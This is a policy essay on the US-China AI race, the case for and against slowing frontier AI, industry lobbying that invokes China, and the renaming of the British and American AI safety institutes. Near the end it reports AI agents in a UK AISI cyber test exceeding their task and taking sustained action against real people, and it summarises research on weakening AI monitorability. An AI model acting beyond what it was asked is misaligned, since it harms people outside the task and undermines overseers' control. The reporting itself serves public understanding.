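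Beijing's diplomacy is just as hard to read. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and the government published an action plan for global AI governance. We wouldn't expect this from a state that thought only of winning, but such proposals are easy to make. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes an earlier Chinese position paper that endorsed responsible development and warned against any framework that might contain China's progress. Abiri reads the warning as a red line against enforceable ceilings.

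The public evidence doesn't support the premise that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are racing, and that may be enough for one version of the disarmament argument. If American laboratories stopped for several years, Alibaba or DeepSeek could pass them even if the Chinese government had never decided to race. The state's intentions matter more for diplomacy. The United States might still dissuade a government that hasn't begun to race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that an American sprint would persuade it that it has to.

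### Would slowing forfeit the lead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The claim depends on three premises. First, a burst of speed must produce a durable lead. Second, oversight must slow development enough that removing it would speed things up noticeably. Third, the security benefit of reaching the frontier first must outweigh the new dangers created by hasty deployment.

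Abiri's evidence on durability comes from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times more AI computing infrastructure than China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times more private AI investment.

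These percentages from early 2025 somewhat overstate the convergence, because the gap between leading models must shrink as they approach a perfect score on a test, whether or not the weaker one has caught up. A lead measured in months is more informative, and by that measure the American lead has lasted. In December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones, and American companies have stronger models that they have not released. But the lead has not grown to anything like the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

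Followers can keep up in several ways. Abiri estimates that DeepSeek spent about $6 million on training to match an American reasoning model in January 2025, compared with roughly $100 million for the American model, though DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. Open publication and researchers who change employers also carry ideas across borders. A spy who copied a model's weights could erase a lead overnight, if the spy's country had the skill and the chips to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put current AI companies at about two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means resisting the most determined operations of a capable state.

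Distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers, requires no break-in. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that an American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

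Who is right matters for the slowdown argument as well as for access controls. If Chinese progress depends mainly on copying, an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies can't distill models that haven't been built. The lead would then shrink less than the disarmament argument predicts. If Chinese laboratories can advance by themselves, as the efficiency of their training suggests they partly can, they would keep advancing and eventually overtake American ones.

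Abiri's finding that leads are short also supports arguments both for and against slowing down. If rivals catch up within months whatever a country does, sacrificing safety for speed gains little. But a country with a lead of only a few months can't stop for long without losing it. Abiri is defending oversight, such as licensing, safety testing and disclosure, not a halt. On whether regulation slows innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can speed it up, with environmental standards for cars as the main precedent. That may be true of safety tests, but it can't be true of a development limit, because the purpose of the limit is to slow development.

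The premise that slowing down forfeits the lead holds if one country halts alone for a long time. It is much weaker for pacing. A delay of a few weeks for testing would use up part of the lead but might leave the rest, and in September 2026 advocates of pacing argued that America's advantage in compute is large enough to allow it.

### Is losing worse than running the race?

This premise requires comparing the expected harms of racing and slowing, which its defenders seldom do. Suppose, for illustration, that racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing control, and that slowing adds 20 points to the chance that the rival comes to dominate. Racing then has the lower expected harm only if rival dominance is more than half as bad as losing control. If slowing added just 5 points, rival dominance would have to be more than twice as bad as losing control.

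Katzke and Futerman use similar figures to show how a government that cared only about its own survival might reason. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It counts Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, because the state would end either way, so it decides to build superintelligence. The physicist Arthur Compton weighed conquest and extinction differently when discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

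Those who favor racing have a serious answer to Compton. Earlier tyrannies ended because soldiers refused orders, dictators died or foreign armies invaded. A regime with superintelligence might be safe from all three, so its rule could be permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable. If they are right, *D* comes close to *L* for anyone who thinks that endless oppression is nearly as bad as extinction. Others will say that people living under a tyranny at least still exist and might one day be free, and game theory cannot settle that disagreement.

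An American victory might also be less of a relief than proponents of the argument assume. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a decisive military technology, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup far easier. The proper comparison is therefore between Chinese dominance and whatever would happen in the United States after it won. This makes winning look less preferable to losing, though someone who trusts American institutions much more than Chinese ones would still prefer to win.

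The probabilities are even harder to settle than the values. Roussel and colleagues support their 15% with surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those answers concern AI in general, while the calculation depends on how much risk racing adds. A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction might think a slower pace would reduce that to 9% or to 2%.

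There are good reasons to think that racing adds risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. Much safety research also consists of tests meant to show when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further, and these are of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping. Defenders of speed reply that safety research depends on capable models, both as objects of study and as assistants, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. That is partly right, but it counts more against a very long halt than against pacing, which still delivers new models. And some of what safety requires, such as legislation or an understanding between Washington and Beijing, takes about as long however good the models are.

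Racing could also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman describe the danger of a preemptive attack, and good security against theft would increase it, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to strike. Rendall and colleagues list starting a war as one of three risks of racing, along with losing anyway and losing control, but they are less sure about an attack. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war over it, and nuclear powers hesitate to bomb each other's data centers. The danger would grow if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion was under way. A race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

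Nobody has shown that losing the AI race is worse than running it. Someone can consistently believe this if they think that humans will probably keep control of AI and that a rival's tyranny would be permanent. But the belief depends on a value judgment and two probabilities that no one has measured, and officials who present it as obvious have not defended those assumptions.

### Could the rivals slow down together?

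The United States and China have no enforceable agreement to slow frontier AI. Abiri reads the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, signed at the first AI safety summit, as containing only one binding commitment, to meet again. American officials have rejected multilateral caps on frontier models on the ground that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. The premise is correct that no agreement exists, but the disarmament argument depends on the stronger claim that governments couldn't reach one even if they tried.

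In a prisoner's dilemma each side would cheat whenever it could, so inspectors would have to catch nearly everything. Katzke and Futerman argue that a stag hunt needs much less inspection, because neither side wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply. How much less depends on the payoffs, which are invented both in their table and in the milder stag hunt above. With their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, which is a low threshold for two states that distrust each other. In the milder version, where the cost of catastrophe is 3, the threshold rises to 67%, which such states would find hard to meet.

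Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose study of arms control Katzke and Futerman use, found that agreements are rare mainly because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often exposes other military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology is used throughout a country's economy and inspectors can't tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Katzke and Futerman admit that this rules out arms control for AI in general. They think a superintelligence project would be different, since it would need very large data centers that satellites can see and would be separate from civilian AI.

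That second point looks weaker in 2026 than it did when they wrote. American companies are pursuing superintelligence through the same models they sell to the public, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from one for next year's commercial product. The size of the data centers helps inspectors for now, but as algorithms improve, developers will need less hardware for the same result. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers could build superintelligence on widely available machines. An agreement based on counting chips might delay superintelligence by years, but probably not by decades.

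Waiting is likely to make agreement harder. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again each round, and AGI may arrive in any round. When AGI is probably far off, the ordinary benefits of steady development matter a lot. As its arrival becomes more likely, they matter less and the prize for finishing first matters more, unless the countries believe the danger outweighs the prize. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

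Governments have other options between a treaty and a sprint besides deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its project. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

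Rendall and colleagues propose sharing safety research, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, because it was safer if both sides had them. No country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so the same reasoning applies to methods for keeping control. Sharing them would make a race less dangerous but wouldn't slow it down.

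## AI companies citing China to argue against regulation

The disarmament argument is about halting or slowing frontier AI, but American technology companies have used the same fear of China to oppose much milder measures, such as privacy rules, safety tests and copyright claims. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer, a publication on AI and politics, gives this example in its 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

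### Four submissions to the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic replied by the March deadline, as did think tanks and trade groups, according to the online journal Just Security. All four companies wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they disagreed about what that required.

OpenAI's submission relied the most on China as an argument. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote in it that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. Lehane credited China with four strategic advantages. It could marshal data, energy and money quickly, and it could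 press countries that wanted its infrastructure loans to adopt its AI. It also benefited from two kinds of law in democratic countries, American state laws on AI and copyright rules that don't clearly protect AI training.

Lehane proposed that the federal government shield AI companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in California's failed safety bill, SB 1047. In return, companies could choose to share information with federal agencies and let them test models. Lehane argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. This is partly true, since a state can do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. But it supports a single set of national rules, and compulsory federal testing would meet that need as well as a voluntary program. Lehane counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures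 but did not estimate how much time the industry would lose to them.

Lehane warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on everything while American companies lose fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission. That is a large exaggeration. Without fair use, companies would have to pay for much of their data and do without some of it. This would be a real setback, but the American industry has far more capital and computing power than its Chinese rivals. And if national security requires access to data, Congress could let companies train on any published work and make them pay the authors.

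OpenAI's other requests follow more directly from the threat from China. It wanted faster permits for power lines, priority orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, and a continued ban on selling advanced chips to China. A country short of electricity will train fewer models. These measures would also save OpenAI money, but that isn't a reason to oppose them.

Meta described the threat differently, writing that open-weight models were essential to beating China and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, had made a similar case in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* when the company opened its Llama models to American national security agencies. Platformer points out that Meta did not mention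 that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. China can download an open model the day it is released, which helps it catch up, so Meta's policy makes sense only if the main danger is that the world will build on Chinese models. Meta also asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, and OpenAI and Google took the same view of copyright, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

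Google also wanted federal law to replace differing state rules, and it complained that export rules placed an unfair burden on American cloud companies. It objected mainly to the diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one.

Anthropic (2025) wanted to tighten the rule. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. It also asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China, and to control the export of certain model weights. These requests would limit a rival country's access to AI, so they follow from the threat if the controls work. Anthropic also had very little to lose from them, because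 it sells no chips and the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Anthropic also cited China as a reason for government testing. The company had found that DeepSeek's R1 model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It concluded that federal agencies should be able to assess any powerful model, foreign or domestic, and that developers should have to test their models if evidence of critical national security risks emerged. OpenAI had cited DeepSeek to argue for a purely voluntary arrangement.

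The finished AI Action Plan gave the companies much of what they wanted, including faster permits, more federal use of AI and pressure on states not to regulate. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the infrastructure measures but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI had once favored stronger regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw a license from a company that broke safety standards. It could have used that power to limit AI development.

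Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much a European-style system of prior approval would harm efforts to win the AI race, and Altman replied that it would be disastrous. He asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri cites this testimony as an example of a framing shared by both parties. Cruz said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

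Altman could fairly say that the facts had changed when DeepSeek released R1 that January, but he had already warned about China in 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". If Altman believed that warning, he later thought licensing was compatible with a Chinese crash program, so fear of China alone cannot explain why he turned against prior approval.

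Politics had also changed with President Trump's return to office. One of his first acts was to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on developers (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's "AI czar", said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Companies that wanted the new administration's help therefore had a strong reason to stop talking about licenses.

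### The fight over state laws

AI companies had most to fear from state regulation, because Congress had passed no general AI law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said he objected because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

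The industry's allies then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements on Facebook and television that year about the AI race and the need to protect America's edge. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and even Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal. Many opponents, including Republican governors, cared more about protecting children, artists and the authority of the states than about competing with China.

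The Senate vote fits securitization theory well, since an audience can accept that a threat exists and still reject the exceptional measure proposed to meet it. Senators of both parties agreed that the United States must beat China, but they didn't accept that as a reason to give up state AI laws for a decade.

Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, kept pushing for it. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Lehane had acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the industry still needed votes there.

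Much of the AI industry's political money went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched one, Leading the Future, in August 2025. Transformer reports that by the spring of 2026 it had raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that it said would help China gain "global AI superiority". That total predates most of the campaign for the November 2026 elections. Meta set up two more super PACs, one of them for California. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

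Sacks kept making this argument after leaving the White House. In June 2026 he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Whether he was right depends on what the rules require. If a law required a 30-day test before each release, American models would reach the public a month later, cutting a lead of six to nine months to five to eight. But the developer could train its next model during the test, so the delays would not add up, and the lead in what American laboratories could build might not shrink at all. Sacks's warning applies much better to limits on development, such as a ceiling on training, than to the testing and disclosure rules that legislators had mostly proposed.

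Sacks also has an argument that does not depend on China. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation in November 2026, Sacks objected to a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He said leading models use about 100 times that many, so the threshold would burden smaller developers and favor the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). This is an ordinary regulatory dispute, and legislators could meet the objection by raising the threshold.

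### Export controls and chip sales

Companies have drawn opposite conclusions about chips from the same rivalry with China. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition could turn out by the time the company expects AI to have transformed the economy. In one, Washington tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government uses near-frontier AI for repression and hacking while selling cheap systems around the world.

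Anthropic argued that China's laboratories have the talent to compete but lack chips. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies make up some of the shortfall by smuggling chips and by renting computers abroad, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. They also distill American models. Anthropic therefore asked Congress and the administration to close these routes and to promote exports of American AI.

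The paper also reverses the usual argument about regulation, which Sacks made when he warned that rules would endanger the lead. Anthropic argued that if the lead is small, companies will skip precautions and governments will be afraid to impose any. It said a longer lead would give democracies "breathing room" and improve the prospects for safety talks with China. This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and use part of the lead for safety, and it has the same gap. Anthropic did not say how large a lead would be enough, and none of its three recommendations would require American developers to be more careful. It also rejected the word "race" because it implies a finish line, yet expected an advantage in compute to compound as AI systems helped to build their successors. If the advantage keeps compounding, there may never be an obvious time to stop extending it.

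Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks agrees on this point, and would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, concludes that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Anthropic replied that Beijing had launched its big semiconductor programs years before the controls and still could not make enough advanced chips. The production figures support Anthropic for the next year or two, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s, when a protected Chinese chip industry might have caught up.

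The administration has moved toward Nvidia's position. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, let sales resume that summer, and later allowed shipments of the more capable H200 under certain conditions, as Rendall and colleagues note. Officials who agree that China must not win can therefore support either selling it chips or withholding them. The choice depends on whether they think dependence on American chips or a shortage of chips holds China back more, and each company holds the belief that suits its business.

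### Where the race narrative came from

Several researchers have asked who persuaded Washington that there was an AI race with China. The best-known answer is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Its central claim, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the actual race to AGI is mostly among US-based companies, and that Western advocates use the story to justify policies that put AI companies' interests ahead of everyone else's.

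*When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the history of the narrative in American politics. The researchers collected advertisements, testimony, industry papers and government contracts, and tracked people's moves between companies, think tanks and government. One of the three co-authors also wrote Transformer's article, which draws mainly on the same research, so the two sources are not independent.

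They date American alarm about Chinese AI to China's 2017 AI plan. Technology companies soon cited China to argue against regulation, and defense contractors cited it to argue for larger military budgets. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, called for more federal research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. People from that commission and from a Georgetown think tank then helped design Biden's chip controls of October 2022. Some of them feared that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, a different group of investors and companies cited the same rivalry to argue for exports and deregulation.

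Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, helped fund two of the think tanks behind the Biden policy. Corporate lobbying alone does not explain the push to race, because some of the people who urged it on Washington were worried about the dangers of AI and were not selling it. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

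*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, places more of the responsibility on government, tracing the idea of an AI cold war largely to state actors and policy commentators. Both accounts can be right. Transformer's chronology begins with a Chinese government plan and the reaction to it in American technology and defense circles. Companies seem to have amplified an existing fear and used it to support their requests. A history based on statements about China can show how often they did this, but not what officials would have believed if the companies had kept quiet.

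### Motive and belief

The companies can reply that they mean what they say, and that officials with nothing to sell agree with them. There is good evidence that officials do agree. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues after R1 appeared that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Axios reported that Biden's senior advisers were blunter about China in private than in public, and that they calculated every move to keep it from getting ahead. This suggests that their fear was real, since people who feign fear usually sound more alarmed in public than in private.

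Officials' agreement with the companies is weaker evidence that the companies are sincere, and weaker still that they are right, because officials get much of their information about frontier AI from them. A better test is whether a company asks for measures that would address its stated fear but that it would rather avoid for business reasons. A laboratory that expects Chinese spies to steal its models should want binding security rules for itself. Even Anthropic, which wrote at length about theft, asked instead for government standards and purchasing incentives. Its acceptance of required testing and of controls on model weights does count in its favor, because both could restrict its products. The calls that some companies made in September 2026 to slow frontier AI would also count in their favor if those companies were prepared to bear the cost.

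Internal documents would be better evidence of whether executives believed their own argument about China. If they wrote to one another about China as they did to Congress, they probably believed it, but if they discussed it mainly as a message that tested well, they may not have. Companies could also state in advance what evidence about China would change their minds about regulation. At present they can oppose regulation whether the American lead is narrow, because China might catch up, or wide, because regulation might squander it.

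A self-interested argument may still be sound, and the merits of Lehane's case for more power lines don't depend on who makes it. Motive matters most when officials can't check a claim themselves, as with Altman's report of a Chinese AGI project in 2017. It matters much less to the effect these arguments have abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan, whose opening line announces a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

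## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes in 2025

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their offices for testing AI models. Both offices dated from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. Britain set up its institute to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its staff studied and defined the risks of AI and advised on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

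Companies voluntarily let both institutes test their models, but neither institute was a regulator. In 2024 the two ran joint tests, and the American institute drafted safety guidance for developers, as NIST announced at the time. The British government planned to go further. Ministers told Parliament that they would place binding requirements on the handful of companies building the most powerful systems and strengthen the British institute's role.

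### Paris, Munich and Washington

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He also warned European governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) treats the speech as the administration's change of course. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI. The British government complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

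Three days after Vance spoke in Paris, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but added that the growth he hoped for depended on mitigating the risks of AI. Vance's speech probably did not cause the change, since three days is a short time to plan it, though ministers could already see the direction of American policy.

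The UK government officially announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In it, Kyle's department gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute had always had.

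On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

Kyle put the word "security" in the British institute's name. Lutnick dismissed earlier talk of security as a pretext, but most of the tasks he gave the American center concerned national security or competition. Its staff were to test models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and assess the state of international competition in AI. They were also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"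 of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of technical standards, and Kyle gave the British institute no similar tasks.

The table compares the two offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a two-year government loan, which brings the American figure for 2026 to about $15 million, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

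| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in 2023 | Evaluate the risks of frontier AI | Define the risks of AI and advise on reducing them |
| Risks named in 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
| Risks dropped in 2025 | Bias, freedom of speech | None by name, but a new focus on "demonstrable risks" |
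| Partners named in 2025 | Home Office, defense laboratory, National Cyber Security Centre | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, White House science office, intelligence agencies |
| Budget in 2026 | $80–90 million | About $15 million, including the loan |
| Staff in 2026 | More than three times the American number | Less than a third of the British number |
| Power over developers | None before or after | None before or after |

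Neither announcement mentioned loss of control. Nearly every harm the two governments listed is one that criminals, terrorists or rival states cause on purpose. We would expect this from Wæver's account of security, since accidents fit its logic badly.

Observers disagreed about what the changes meant. On one view, the new language protected technical work that politicians might otherwise have attacked. Critics can easily accuse a "safety" office of policing speech, but few politicians object when government scientists check whether a chatbot can help make nerve gas. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the American change as continuing a core mission that both parties supported.

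Others thought the governments had narrowed the institutes' public purpose. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the American renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. *Computing* predicted that the British institute would stop working on the risks of AI, bias and free speech, and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime.

### The British institute after the change

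Computing's prediction was mostly wrong. In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. On December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) followed it with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. They argue that because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, people need to be able to catch an AI agent when it does something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

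This is research on loss of control, even though ministers had left that danger out of their announcement. The institute also encountered a small version of the problem in its own testing. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task in one of its cyber tests and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most of the work around the start of October.

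The test was meant to measure what an attacker could do with AI, which is a security question in the ordinary sense. The failure was one of safety, because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do. The National Cyber Security Centre, one of the partners named in 2025, helped the institute fix its defenses. In this case, at least, closer ties with a security agency helped the institute study dangerous models more safely.

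Those ties have grown. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. But UK AISI says its official mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which covers accidents as well as attacks.

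Companies seem to value the British institute's work. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the American center. The institute says it has also committed more than £15 million in grants for outside research.

In Britain, the record mostly suggests that technical work on severe risks survived the change of language. It is less clear that the new name saved this work, because the government had promised to strengthen the institute under its old name and nobody has shown that it faced abolition. The institute's public purpose did narrow in one respect, since people can no longer expect it to study bias in, for example, hiring systems. This may have been a small loss in practice if Hogarth is right about what the team had been doing before the change.

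The institute's lack of legal power matters more for slowing AI. Kyle's announcement didn't repeat the promise of binding requirements, and in July 2026 the institute still had no regulatory powers of its own. Its researchers can show that oversight is getting harder, which is evidence an advocate of a halt would want, but they can't stop a company from training its next model.

### The American center after the change

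Much of the technical work continued in the United States too. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that May to supply models with few or no guardrails for testing, on terms similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2024.

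The center's work on chemical weapons shows the same continuity. In February 2025, before the renaming, the institute and the company Scale AI agreed to develop tests together. The first result, a chemistry test, appeared in October 2026, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. The government chose the subject, and the test consists of 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends, such as how to synthesize a protein. Scale tried it on roughly 30 leading models. The best answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

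The center has also continued to publish guidance for other testers. On November 24 it released a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know.

However, the center's best-known public evaluations since the renaming have been of Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported shortcomings and security risks. That November, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

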